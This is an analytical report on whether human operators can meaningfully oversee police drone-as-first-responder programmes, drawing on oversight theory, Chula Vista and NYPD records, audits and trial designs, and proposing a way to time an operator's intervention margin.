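# Human oversight of police drones when decisions take seconds

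## How a police drone response works and what real oversight requires

A drone as first responder (DFR) programme keeps small drones at fixed points around a city and sends one to an emergency call, often before any officer gets there. A person in a control room flies the drone or supervises the software that flies it, watches the live video, and tells officers what it shows. Departments call this person a teleoperator or a remote pilot; "operator" here covers both. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023) traces the idea to Chula Vista, California, whose police department started the first programme in October 2018 during a federal trial of drones in shared airspace. DFR does not include drones that officers carry in patrol cars and fly themselves at the scene.

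Most police drones only observe. The published policies of Chula Vista, Brookhaven in Georgia and Montgomery County in Maryland all prohibit arming them, according to *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for police agencies from the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center (CJTTEC). So apart from the filming itself, the harm a drone can do comes mostly from officers on the ground acting on mistakes passed on by someone at a screen. The operator is usually in the best position to catch such a mistake, but having an operator does not guarantee that the operator can catch it in the time available. Oversight is nominal if it is formally in place but would not change the outcome when the system is wrong.

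### How many programmes there are

The largest published figures count federal waivers, which only give agencies permission to fly. US rules normally require a drone pilot to keep the aircraft in sight. To fly one across town from a desk, a police department needs a Part 91 waiver of that rule from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reports from a freedom of information release that more than 1,000 public safety agencies received a waiver between April 2025 and February 2026. The FAA had granted only 976 in the previous seven years.

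Part of the jump reflects easier paperwork. In April 2025 the FAA shortened its review, which had often taken several months, to about a week for most applicants. The new process also lets an agency combine older waivers into a single approval, so some of the thousand probably had permission already, and adding the two totals would count them twice. The list includes fire departments and emergency managers as well as police, and EFF notes that not every department on it has launched a programme.

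Counts of working programmes are much lower and less precise than the count of waivers. King and colleagues counted at least 16 in August 2023, among nearly 18,000 US police agencies. After the FAA's change, CJTTEC reported "several dozen" and said the exact number was unknown. The number flying in late 2026 probably lies between those dozens and the thousand-odd waivers. Some programmes are easy to confirm, such as the one in Greeley, Colorado, where the police department announced that it began flying on 26 March 2026, with four docked drones for serious crashes, disturbances involving weapons and searches for lost people.

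### One call, from alert to return

When someone reports a man with a gun outside a shop, the call reaches the drone team through the computer-aided dispatch system, the software in which call-takers log emergencies. Some departments also stream the caller's live voice. In Brookhaven, a dispatcher listens in and runs through a mental checklist of what kind of call it is, whether the drone would have a clear line of sight, and whether it would show anything useful before officers arrive. If a flight seems worthwhile, the dispatcher asks a pilot on one of two rooftops to launch. People make the decisions at this stage, using information relayed by software. They can reverse a bad decision within minutes by sending a drone late or rerouting one already in the air, though a late drone may miss what it was meant to see.

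Some products automate even the decision to launch. CJTTEC describes software from Aerodome, now part of the surveillance company Flock Safety, that can determine whether an emergency call warrants a drone and launch the nearest one. More commonly, a pilot launches the drone, either at the site or from the control room. In automatic launches, an outside signal such as a gunshot sensor triggers the drone. How often this happens is hard to tell from what vendors publish. Jones (2026), writing for the equipment maker Motorola Solutions, describes drones that departments can set to launch as soon as a high-priority call enters the dispatch system. A trade-site announcement, The Droning Company's *Skydio DFR Command Surpasses 10 Million Calls for Service*, describes gunshot alerts that "automatically initiate" launches of drones made by Skydio, an American manufacturer. But in Skydio's own account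 of Omaha, the alert appears on the operator's screen and the pilot launches the drone from it. Miami Beach is testing launches triggered by an officer's body camera but still flies most of its missions by hand.

An operator can recall a drone that should not have been launched at any point in its flight, so there are also minutes to correct this mistake. But some departments record on the way out, so the drone may already have filmed many back gardens by the time it turns round.

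Once the drone is up, software can do most of the flying. Skydio's *How to use DFR Command*, the maker's manual, describes an aircraft that flies itself to the scene and avoids obstacles without manual input. Skydio's *DFR Command*, a product page, adds automatic separation from the company's other drones and a display of nearby aircraft that broadcast their position. The operator doesn't have to steer, so they can study the call and think about the response. The irreversible error during this flight is a collision, and there may be only seconds to prevent one. Early programmes also stationed a licensed pilot on the roof with a controller, who could take over if a low helicopter appeared. The operator indoors might not know about the helicopter until it crossed the camera's view. Skydio's *FAQs about DFR* treats rooftop crews as a temporary step on the way to docks, the weatherproof stations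 that charge and launch drones with nobody present. A department that switches to docks relies on sensors, instead of a rooftop pilot, to detect other aircraft.

At the scene, the operator points the camera, zooms, switches to thermal imaging and tries to work out what is going on. First impressions can be wrong, as in a Santa Monica case that King and colleagues describe. Police sent a drone to a report of teenagers with a gun, and the video almost immediately showed one of them pulling what looked like a handgun from a pocket. Later footage showed a gas cartridge, which suggested a BB gun, and the operator's team told the officers while they were still driving there. The team had minutes to correct the mistake only because no officers had arrived yet, and would have had seconds if officers had already been facing the teenager.

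If the person moves away, the operator can select them on the screen and let the software keep them in frame. Skydio calls this feature Shadow. The operator can easily correct a wrong selection while the right person is still in frame, but may be unable to afterward.

The drone team then reports what it sees by radio. In Miami Beach, a civilian employee flies the drone and interprets the scene, while a sworn officer talks to dispatch and to the units on the way. In many programmes, officers and supervisors can also watch the video. A second transmission can correct a false report if it reaches officers before they act on the first one. The team has minutes to send it while officers are en route, but seconds once they can see the suspect.

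Reports can also make a situation seem safer than it is. Chula Vista says that about a quarter of its drone calls end without needing a ground unit, and in each of those someone has to judge that nothing more is going on. In one case, a caller reported a fight at a petrol station, but the operator saw none and phoned the clerk, who came outside and confirmed that the men had left. There is usually time for a call like that before cancelling officers. The drone then flies home, on command or by itself, and a second one takes over if the scene still needs watching. The flight log and video are stored, and staff write up the mission. Correcting errors in that record can wait for days.

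### What counts as meaningful control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many states agreed that people should keep control over lethal force but few could say what that control consisted of. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based a definition on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their everyday actions. They argue that being present is not enough for control, since a person can have a working button and still lack the information or the options to use it well.

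Their definition has two necessary conditions. One, which they call tracking (not in the sense of cameras following people), requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. If the relevant facts or reasons changed, its behavior would change to match. They illustrate failure with an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies very well but turned out to rely on the snow in the background. A gunshot sensor that reacts to fireworks has the same defect, because it responds to bangs when the police care about shootings.

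The reasons can belong to designers, legislators or whoever wrote the policy, not only to the operator, so an automatic launch rule could in principle be under meaningful control with nobody at the desk. It could still be a bad rule, since the paper treats control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system. The paper also concedes that people may disagree about whose reasons count. They surely will with a police drone, because the caller, the department and the family whose garden lies under the flight path want different things from it.

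The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what its effects may be, and that same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. In the paper's military example, this condition fails because programmers know the machine's limits but think only commanders are responsible for its use, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. The same could happen with police drones if an engineer at the vendor knows how often the software loses people in a crowd, but the chief signed the policy without asking.

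These conditions apply to the whole chain, from the factory to the control room. For the person on shift, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a closer test. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a supervisor is effective if and only if four things are true:

- **Causal power.** The supervisor can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
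- **Epistemic access.** The supervisor knows enough about the situation, the risk and what an intervention would do. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** The supervisor can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion or a job too dull to hold anyone's attention can remove this.
- **Fitting intentions.** The supervisor actually wants to reduce the risk.

Speed alone does not rule oversight out on this account. Someone who slams the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot hits a worker has made a real decision, in the authors' view. They do list time pressure among the things that get in the way. A few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and an override that stays available for a split second may be gone before a hand reaches it. In police work time runs short so often, and at such different rates from one step to the next, that it deserves a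 question of its own. Put to a particular error, the conditions then become four questions:

1. Could the operator see the error?
2. Was there time to act between the first sign of it and the moment it became impossible to stop? (That interval is the intervention window.)
3. Could the operator stop it?
4. Was the operator free and disposed to do so?

Oversight of an action is meaningful to the extent that the answer to all four questions is yes, and a clear no to any one of them makes it nominal. Between these extremes, oversight is a matter of degree, as Sterz and colleagues accept for their own conditions. The same operator on the same shift may have real control over one step and none over the next.

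The answers also affect each other. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the drone's crash than those who had one. This finding is about how people felt, not how well they performed, but an operator who feels like a bystander seems likely to watch less closely.

### Two test cases

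Suppose a gunshot sensor mistakes fireworks for shots and a drone takes off automatically. At that moment the operator has little information to check the alert against. There may be no emergency call yet, since Skydio notes that gunshot alerts frequently come in before one. The drone's camera provides evidence of the error when it reaches the scene, perhaps a minute or two later. That delay does little harm, because the operator can recall the drone at any time and no officer has yet acted on its video.

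The fourth question is the weaker point, because an operator who recalls a drone from what turns out to be a real shooting will have to explain the decision, while nobody is likely to ask about a pointless flight that was completed. Sterz and colleagues raise a related worry that if rules require a report after every override, people who expect to have trouble justifying one may stop overriding.

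So the operator can have real oversight of the flight, but hardly any of the launch. The drone was set to take off by default if nobody responded, and it launched before anyone could refuse. Whoever chose the trigger, possibly months earlier, controlled that decision. Omaha's arrangement reverses the default, so the drone does not fly unless someone clicks. This is an improvement, though a smaller one than it looks, because a pilot who knows only what the alert shows can do little except agree with it. The click becomes a real check when the pilot can compare the alert with other evidence, such as a caller's voice or a nearby street camera.

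The second case is hypothetical. Officers are chasing a man in a dark jacket, and the software is keeping him in frame. He passes under a tree together with another man in a similar jacket, and when they come out, the software is following the other man. The picture looks the same as before, with a man in a dark jacket moving in the centre. The error is visible for only a second or two. After that, someone watching could notice it only by remembering a detail such as the first man's shoes.

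The time left to correct a mistake depends on how far away the officers are. If they are three minutes away, an operator with doubts can zoom out and look for the first man, but if they are round the corner, they may seize the second man before the operator has time to do so. The operator can drop the track at any time and say on the radio that the suspect is lost. This stops the error from spreading, but the operator may be unable to find the right man again.

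Keeping the operator's attention on the track is the harder problem. Skydio presents the feature as "reducing cognitive load on the operators", and an operator who no longer has to follow someone will sensibly look at the map or talk to the officers. That is usually a good use of the tool, but in this case the operator may miss the moment when the two men crossed. Unless a warning or a second person directs the operator back to that moment, oversight of the track is probably nominal, even with a skilled and conscientious operator.

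### The case against relying on operators

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world that call for people to supervise public-sector algorithms. The weakest restrict only decisions made "solely" by machine, so an agency can comply by giving a person a token role. Others require human discretion. The strictest require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the supervisor can override the algorithm, understands it and does not rely on it too heavily.

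Green finds little evidence that people can do what these policies require. People often override an algorithm's good advice and accept its bad advice, and explanations of its output can make them trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking for oneself, persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. Green's examples include London officers using live facial recognition, who judged its matches correct three times as often as they were, and Detroit police, who arrested a man because of a match that was plainly wrong.

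Much of this evidence concerns scores and predictions that a judge or a caseworker could think over at some length, which cuts both ways for drones. Operators have far less time. They also have live video of the thing itself, which a judge reading a risk score does not, and in Santa Monica continued watching was enough to correct a false impression. (That impression was a person's own, though, and not a machine's confident label, so the case says little about automation bias.)

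Green's second charge, which applies no matter how well operators perform, is that a human in the loop makes a doubtful system look safe enough to buy and then provides someone to blame when it fails. After the Detroit arrest, the police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigators. But the department's leaders had chosen a tool that the chief himself admitted was wrong 96% of the time. Green also argues that even perfect oversight would leave some objections unanswered, because they are objections to surveillance itself, even when the system works flawlessly.

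*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this shifting of blame after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the local police chief suggested early on that Uber was probably not at fault and left open charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the safety features Volvo had built into the car were off whenever Uber's system was driving.

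Operators are not always blamed. Technicians who ran the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, largely escaped blame. They had no way of seeing the fault, and months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer before the press covered the story. A police drone incident would probably look more like Tempe, with a video, an identifiable operator and public anger within hours. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of drone swarms in emergency response, also predicts that the operator will be blamed, and adds that what operators see has already passed through layers of filtering and scoring they did not choose.

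Elish's argument, combined with Sterz and colleagues' definition, has an awkward consequence for police departments. Under that definition, a supervisor is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and effective oversight requires all three. To justify disciplining an operator over a wrongful arrest, a department therefore has to show that the operator could have seen the error and stopped it. If it can't show that, it also can't claim that it had a safeguard.

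The reply to the sceptics is that these failures happen when the conditions are missing, and that someone can supply them. Sterz and colleagues read the research as mixed, with documented cases of operators catching automated errors. They suggest practising on deliberate system faults, letting supervisors slow the system down, and having people form a judgement before they see the machine's output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds job design to the list, on the theory that people who find the work meaningful are more likely to approach it with the right intentions.

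Air traffic control is well equipped for human oversight. In the example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), controllers know their airspace thoroughly and may override or ignore an automated recommendation on the spot, while supervisors watch workload and system performance across several sectors. Drone programmes are less well equipped. The federal certificate that every operator must hold requires a written exam but no flying test, and CJTTEC found little research on how to staff a control room. Miami Beach requires 80 hours of its own training, but flying practice does not necessarily teach operators to notice when a track has jumped.

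Green grants that better design would help. Asking people for a preliminary judgement before showing them the algorithm's answer has improved results in some experiments, though Green considers it an open empirical question how far such gains can go. The main disagreement is over who must provide proof in the meantime. Green would have an agency publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it adopts the system. In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) propose compatible requirements for military surveillance drones, which an outsider can check before and after a flight without relying on assumptions about the drone's inner workings or the operator's technical fluency.

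That burden looks easy to meet for recalling a mistaken launch, since the operator has minutes to act and a working recall command. It is much harder to meet when the drone's tracking jumps to the wrong man, because a department would first need records of how often tracking jumps, how often operators notice, and how long they take.

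## What city drone records show and leave out

The drone records that police departments publish mostly contain facts about flights, such as when a drone took off, where it went and what kind of call it was sent to. Outsiders can learn something about supervision from these facts. For example, if a flight matches no emergency call, they can ask who sent the drone and why. But a flight log begins at take-off, so it omits launches that operators refused. It also doesn't show whether anyone was watching during a flight or whether the operator caught a mistake.

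### The usual fields and the missing ones

Chula Vista's police publish the path of each drone flight and the reason for the call, according to The Marshall Project (2023), a criminal justice news outlet. In one week of July 2023, the reasons ranged from robbery and assault to public indecency and welfare checks. The New York City Police Department's (NYPD) first published drone policy, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), required its drone unit to keep a fuller log, recording the date, time, place, purpose and length of every flight, the pilot's name and the person who authorised it. The NYPD's public *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations Report* gives only quarterly counts by reason and borough. Departments also like to report one outcome, the share of calls that ended without an officer.

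To judge oversight, an outsider would need another set of records, about what operators decided and how busy they were at the time.

| Missing record | What an outsider could learn from it | Time the operator has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Launches refused, with reasons | Whether operators ever turn down a flight | Minutes, since they can also recall a drone in the air |
| Alerts rejected, and what each alert turned out to be | Whether operators check alerts or simply accept them | Seconds before an automatic launch, minutes after it |
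| Tracks corrected or dropped, timed to the second | How often software follows the wrong person, and how fast operators notice | Often a second or two |
| Radio reports withdrawn or corrected | Whether the correction reached officers before they acted | Minutes while officers are driving, seconds once they arrive |
| Later contacts about calls closed without an officer | How often the operator missed something | Minutes to hours |
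| Calls, drones and hours per operator | Whether the operator had attention to spare | The whole shift |

None of these counts means much alone. Suppose an operator accepts all 200 alerts that arrive in a month. If 190 were real incidents, accepting everything wasted ten flights. If only 40 were real, the operator approved 160 mistakes and the approval step was a formality, but the flight log would look the same.

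A log that rounds to the nearest minute is precise enough for launches, but not for checking how quickly an operator reacted when the drone's tracking jumped from one man to another under a tree. That would require the times of the jump and the reaction, both to the second. Departments have an obvious reason not to volunteer these times, since records of operators' mistakes could lead to lawsuits.

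### Chula Vista's flights

Chula Vista has the longest record of any DFR programme. Its police used drones on about 1,000 calls in 2019 and 4,600 in 2023, when drones went to 5% of the department's calls, according to Government Technology, a trade magazine. Nearly 12% of drone dispatches were for a disturbance involving a person, and 6% were for mental health evaluations. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reported that the programme had passed 25,000 missions by 8 May 2026.

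Published figures on Chula Vista's police drones are hard to reconcile. Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024) gave 20,000 flights as of June 2024, and inewsource (2026), a San Diego investigative newsroom, gave nearly 24,000 as of January 2026. That is roughly 210 flights a month between the two dates, against nearly 400 calls a month in 2023. The programme may have slowed down, or the sources may be counting different things, since calls, missions and flights are separate units and a second drone sometimes relieves the first. Anyone calculating an error rate has to settle this first, because the rate depends on which unit is the denominator.

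The magazine WIRED has made the most thorough use of these records so far, analysing nearly 10,000 flights from July 2021 to September 2023. Slashdot's *Should Police Departments Use Drones?* (2024) quotes WIRED's finding that about one in ten flights on the department's public portal had no stated purpose and could not be connected to any relevant emergency call. WIRED also used the flight paths to show that the city's poorer residents were far more exposed to the drones than wealthier ones. Flight paths show where drones go, but they are much less help in working out why a particular drone took off.

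Around 1,000 flights, or one in ten, have the same blank on the portal, but they weren't necessarily unauthorised. An officer may have asked for a drone by radio, or an operator may have diverted one that was already flying. Some could be tests, or flights where somebody forgot to fill in a box. Others could be drones that operators sent to look around without a call, as critics fear.

The Chula Vista Police Department's *Drone Program* states that department policy prohibits using drones for general surveillance or general patrol. The policy also forbids officers to intentionally record places where people can reasonably expect privacy, except with a warrant or in an emergency. The department told inewsource that it had used residents' feedback in designing the programme. However, the rule against patrol flights does not show what happened on a flight with no recorded purpose, and the department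 has resisted releasing the video that might show it.

Time pressure can't explain the missing reasons, because an operator can record the reason for a flight after the drone lands. If supervisors see only what the portal displays, they can't check why one in ten flights was launched.

The department's internal database may well hold more than it publishes. In August 2023 Dhruv Mehrotra filed a public records request, posted on MuckRock (2023), for the structure of every database that Chula Vista's police use to track drone flights and for any complaints containing the word "drone". Asking for the structure first is a good tactic for anyone investigating a programme, because it shows which fields exist. The department then can't easily say that it doesn't collect information when it merely doesn't publish it.

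Departments fill part of the gap with success stories. In one from Chula Vista, a man seemed to be holding a gun until the drone's camera zoomed in and the operator saw a cigarette lighter. Captain John English, who oversees the programme, called the drone "probably the best de-escalation tool". Like the BB gun case in Santa Monica, the story shows that an operator can catch a mistake about a gun. It is little evidence of how often that happens, because it covers only one of four possible outcomes. The operator can also correctly confirm a gun, mistake a lighter for a gun, or mistake a gun for a lighter. To know how reliable operators are, a department would have to count all four outcomes, including the mistakes it would rather not publicise.

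### Calls closed without an officer

Departments most readily cite the calls that a drone resolves by itself. In Oceanside, California, where a one-year trial programme began in August 2025, drones respond to 20 to 30 calls a week. Lieutenant Michael Provence, who heads the programme, told inewsource that nearly a third of those calls no longer needed an officer. Chula Vista puts its share at about a quarter. In Montgomery County, drone pilots decided that nobody needed to attend in person in 19.5% of 652 deployments, according to the University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*.

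The Oceanside and Chula Vista figures come from the police. An academic compiled the Montgomery County figure, but from the judgements of the department's own pilots.

Ranking the three places by these shares would be unwise because their drones answer different kinds of calls. Oceanside's typically go only to calls about crimes, while Montgomery County's also look for missing people. A department could raise its share by sending drones to more trivial calls. Officers who drive to a call also often find that everyone has left, so some of these calls would have come to nothing anyway, and the drone may have saved only a trip.

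Each closure is also an operator's decision, and it can be wrong. An operator may see an empty car park and conclude that a fight is over when it has moved into a stairwell. A call can also look finished from the air when the woman who asked for help comes to the door and waves the drone away because the man she called about is standing behind her.

Deciding not to send an officer allows an operator more time than any other task. Montgomery County's pilots can phone the caller for more information, and a department can still send an officer ten minutes later. But the operator has no signal that the decision was wrong. A person whom police wrongly stop will usually protest, while a person who needed help and didn't get it may never call again. If they do, that call may be the first sign of the error, and it may come hours later.

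A department that wanted to find its wrong closures could do several things:

- Search for repeat calls from the same address, or about the same person, over the next few days.
- Match closures by time and place against later crime reports and ambulance calls.
- Phone a sample of callers the next day and ask what happened.
- Send an officer anyway to a random sample of calls that the operator would have closed, without telling the officer what the operator concluded.

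The searches take little effort, but they miss people who gave up on the police. Sending officers to a random sample is the most convincing check, but it takes the most effort and uses up some of the time that drones are supposed to save. The sample also has to be fairly large. If Montgomery County had checked one closure in ten, officers would have made 13 visits, and finding no errors would still be compatible with a true error rate of about 20%. Even finding no errors in all 127 closures would only rule out a rate much above 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

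A review that relies on video must also happen before the footage is deleted. Chula Vista's policy is to delete footage after 90 days if it doesn't show a crime, according to the San Diego television station CBS 8. Footage from a wrongly closed call would probably be deleted on that schedule, because the operator has already decided that it shows nothing.

### What the evaluations measure

Researchers have begun to test DFR programmes more formally, mostly to find out whether drones save time. The Montgomery County figures come from a trial by Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who spent 20 years as a police officer in Salt Lake City. The trial ran from December 2025 to April 2026, and the University of South Carolina calls it the world's first randomised controlled trial of DFR. Drones reached almost half of their calls before a dispatcher had assigned an officer. Response times also improved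 on calls that no drone attended, which Mourtgos takes as a sign that drones relieved officers of work. That is plausible, but only if other factors, such as staffing and the number of calls, stayed about the same.

The results published so far don't measure operator error or cover the use of force. The 19.5% figure is based on the pilots' own judgments, and the results include no check on their accuracy. Mourtgos suggests that officers who know where an armed suspect is may be able to make an arrest without incident, but this is still a hypothesis. A second study, with a large urban department, measures how long officers take to resolve a call after they respond. Mourtgos planned to publish it in summer 2026 and to use it to examine whether drones affect the use of force.

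The San Francisco Police Department is running its own drone experiment, so the evaluation is not independent. Coles (2026) registered the plan in advance in *Trial Phoenix*, which at least makes it harder to change the questions after seeing the results. The department chose one district for the drones and another for comparison. In the drone district, the pilot flips a coin for each suitable low-priority call to decide whether to send a drone. The department planned to cover about 2,500 calls a month there for three months, with flights due to run from 18 May to 31 August 2026. The registration contains no results.

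The coin is a weak point because a pilot who thinks a call looks interesting or hopeless can flip again without anyone else knowing. A computer that assigned calls and kept a record would remove the temptation.

Still, this design could reveal something about operator error, though perhaps unintentionally. The trial compares drone calls with calls of the same type that officers attended, and one of its main outcomes is call disposition, meaning how each call ended. If the coin is fair, the two groups should contain about the same number of real problems. If officers found something that needed action in 10 of every 100 calls and drones found it in only 4, the operators would probably be missing things. The gap wouldn't all be error, because an officer's arrival can start an argument that ends in an arrest, but it would be a good reason to look at individual closures.

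The trial doesn't measure force against the public. Its only safety outcome concerns officers, and it measures this indirectly, by checking whether drones take over the types of call in which officers tend to get hurt. Low-priority calls are also unlikely to show errors that have to be caught in seconds, since they seldom involve fast-moving confrontations with officers.

*Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026) is the most critical assessment. The Criminal Law & Justice Center at the University of California, Berkeley, prepared it for the city's Police Accountability Board. Maftah recommends that Berkeley reject its police department's proposal for a drone as first responder (DFR) programme. She accepts that drones arrive faster, but rates the evidence that they calm situations as "anecdotal only".

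The review is a desk study. It compares changes in San Francisco's clearance rates, the share of crimes that police count as solved, before and after the city began using drones. Average growth in clearances dropped by 85.7 percentage points in crimes for which police flew many drones, and rose by 29.7 in crimes with few or no drone flights. Maftah rightly describes the comparison as descriptive, not causal. The result also depends on two of the seven crime categories. Assault clearances rose by 264% in the year before drones, and arson clearances rose by 199% in the year after. Without those two categories, the result reverses, with growth up by 4 points in the high-drone crimes and down by about 32 in the others. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for or against drones.

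Apart from that comparison, Maftah opposes the purchase because of constitutional risks, missing costs and the lack of any measure of success in Berkeley's proposed policy. If the city goes ahead, Maftah wants it to write binding targets into law before a trial begins, covering response time, compliance with warrant rules, fair distribution across neighbourhoods and cost. These targets don't cover operator error, so a programme could meet them all while its operators regularly misreported what they saw.

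### New York's policy and practice

In New York, outsiders can compare what the police department writes about its drones with how it uses them. A city law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, requires the NYPD to publish policies for its surveillance tools, and an inspector general outside the department audits those policies every year.

The NYPD's current drone policy, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (February 2026), describes what the software can do, which the 2021 version did not. A drone can circle a scene or fly a set route, such as back and forth along a beach. In a chase, it can use object recognition to follow a person or vehicle. According to the policy, all of this happens "under the supervision of the UAS [drone] pilot."

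That phrase covers both a pilot watching a beach patrol, who has minutes to notice that the drone is in the wrong place, and a pilot watching the software follow a man through a crowd, who may have only a second to notice a mistake. The policy doesn't specify how many drones a pilot may supervise, whether the pilot must confirm the person the software has picked, or what the drone does if the pilot fails to react.

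The NYPD has also changed what it denies about its drones. In 2021 it stated that they used no video analytics, which is software that interprets images. The 2026 policy omits that statement and keeps narrower denials about facial recognition and most biometric measurement. A table at the front of the 2026 policy also lists the removal of a statement that the drones do not use artificial intelligence or machine learning. The same table appears in the April 2021 policy, so the NYPD dropped that statement five years earlier, between the draft and the final text. It said it did so because members of the public had pointed out that those terms lack standard definitions.

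The New York City Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2024) examined the police drone programme. The policy then in force, updated in 2023, required two human checks on every launch: a senior officer had to request the drone, and a specialist technical unit had to decide whether the request was appropriate. In practice, several other units flew drones without involving the technical unit, and drone-as-first-responder (DFR) pilots listened to emergency calls and could launch without any request.

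A New Yorker who read the policy would have believed that supervisors checked launches, but they took no part in launching these flights. This is an extreme form of nominal oversight. Launching without their approval does have a reasonable defence, because two layers of approval take time, a robbery may be over before a captain has picked up the phone, and a pilot can always recall the drone.

The audit also found that the drones could do more on their own than the public knew. The NYPD's list of 98 drones included six Nightingale Blackbirds, which, according to the manufacturer, can launch in response to a security alarm and fly a patrol without a pilot. Some of the NYPD's DJI drones could automatically keep the camera centred on a person or vehicle. The inspector general found nothing in the department's records showing that it was using these features, though the NYPD planned to have DFR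 drones fly themselves to calls.

The audit's biggest problem was missing records. In May 2024 the inspector general asked for deployment records from every unit since the programme began. Some arrived on 13 December, five days before the report came out. They covered only the Transit Bureau, which mostly used drones to spot people riding on top of subway trains, so the inspector general could not assess whether the NYPD was following its own policy. The office also never received a copy of the federal waiver that let DFR drones fly without an observer on the roof, although officials said they were still using observers.

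The public counts list 2,871 deployments in the first nine months of 2024, including 1,715 DFR flights. The next largest category, with 817 deployments, was "public safety, emergency, or other situation with the approval of the Chief of Department", up from 5 in all of 2022. That label mainly identifies who approved the flights, so a reader can't tell from it what the drones were for.

The NYPD accepted all ten of the inspector general's recommendations in a March 2025 letter (NYPD, 2025). By April 2026 it had fully implemented seven, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's status report, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026). For example, the policy now covers the fleet's capabilities and makes clear that every pilot needs a federal certificate. The other three are partly done, but the NYPD still hasn't set out the reporting structure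 for drone operations, explained which units are responsible for keeping drone data, or made clear that drone operations now run independently of the technical unit.

All ten recommendations were for updates to the NYPD's written policy, so the department could implement seven of them by describing its practice more accurately, without changing how anyone supervises a drone. Accurate description is a fair aim for a disclosure law, and the 2026 policy discloses more than the old one. For instance, it allows any member of the department to request a drone in an emergency and keeps senior approval for everything else. However, none of the ten recommendations was for the NYPD to hand over the deployment records that the inspector general couldn't get.

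The next auditor should have more records to work with. The NYPD now documents every mission on a deployment form, with the flight data entered automatically, and keeps drone video for 39 months instead of 30 days. An auditor with access to both could pick 50 chases at random and check whether the software ever switched to the wrong person. They would have to watch the video to find out, because the policy doesn't require pilots to record when they correct a track or take back control.

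## Time available and time needed to stop a wrong action

Police flight logs don't show how long operators take to catch a mistake, but anyone with the video, the radio recording and a stopwatch can work much of it out. The operator uses up part of the intervention window in seeing the first sign of an error, making sense of it and responding. What is left before the error becomes impossible to stop is the time margin:

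time margin = intervention window − (link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + acting)

Link delay is the time the video takes to reach the operator plus the time a command takes to reach the drone. A negative margin means the correction came too late. If the margin is positive, there was enough time, but the operator must also have a working way to stop the error and be willing to use it.

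### Timing one decision

Each margin applies to one error and one way of stopping it. Dropping a wrong track takes a click, while warning officers about it takes a radio call, so the same mistake can have two different margins. Once the error and the remedy are fixed, the measurement has five steps:

1. Find the first video frame in which the error is visible, then the last moment at which a correction would still have prevented the harm. The time between them is the intervention window.
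2. Point the drone's camera at a running clock, and film that clock and the operator's screen together. The difference between the two readings is the video delay. For a remedy that goes through the drone, add the time from the click to the drone's first response.
3. Count noticing from the error's appearance on the operator's screen to the first observable reaction, such as a mouse movement or a "hang on".
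4. Count understanding and deciding from that reaction to the start of the command or radio call.
5. Count acting from there until the correction takes effect, minus any command delay already counted in step 2. For a radio call, that means until the officers have heard it and stopped.

If the recording's timestamps show when each frame reached the control room, the time available already excludes the video delay, so subtracting the delay would count it twice.

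In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues built a timeline of this kind for 12 military drone pilots avoiding other aircraft in a simulator. They used software logs and voice and screen recordings to time-stamp eight stages, from the alert to the end of the manoeuvre. They had trouble isolating the choice of manoeuvre, because a pilot could be thinking about it at any point between the alert and the final command. That is a good reason to measure understanding and deciding together.

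The pilots were timed from an alert. A tracker that switches to the wrong person may not give one, so someone has to find the switch in the video afterwards. Research on drivers who take over without being asked has the same difficulty. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads and timed them from the moment the car's automation switched off. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before then. A drone log that records only when the operator took control would likewise miss the start of the operator's reaction.

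Their data also show why the time needed to act should be counted until the correction works. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off and the driver took over. In 78.5% of these cases the danger then increased, with the shortest time to a collision lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before.

### Flights take minutes and arrests take seconds

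A launch is easy to reconsider because the flight takes time. Tucson, Arizona, expects the drones in its new one-year trial to reach scenes within two to three minutes (Cree, 2026, *Tucson launches drone response program for some 911 calls*). Skydio's *Drone as First Responder in Action* gives a faster average of 88 seconds for top-priority calls in Redmond, Washington. Even at that speed, an operator who begins to doubt a call 30 seconds into the flight has nearly a minute to check with the dispatcher and turn the drone round before it arrives.

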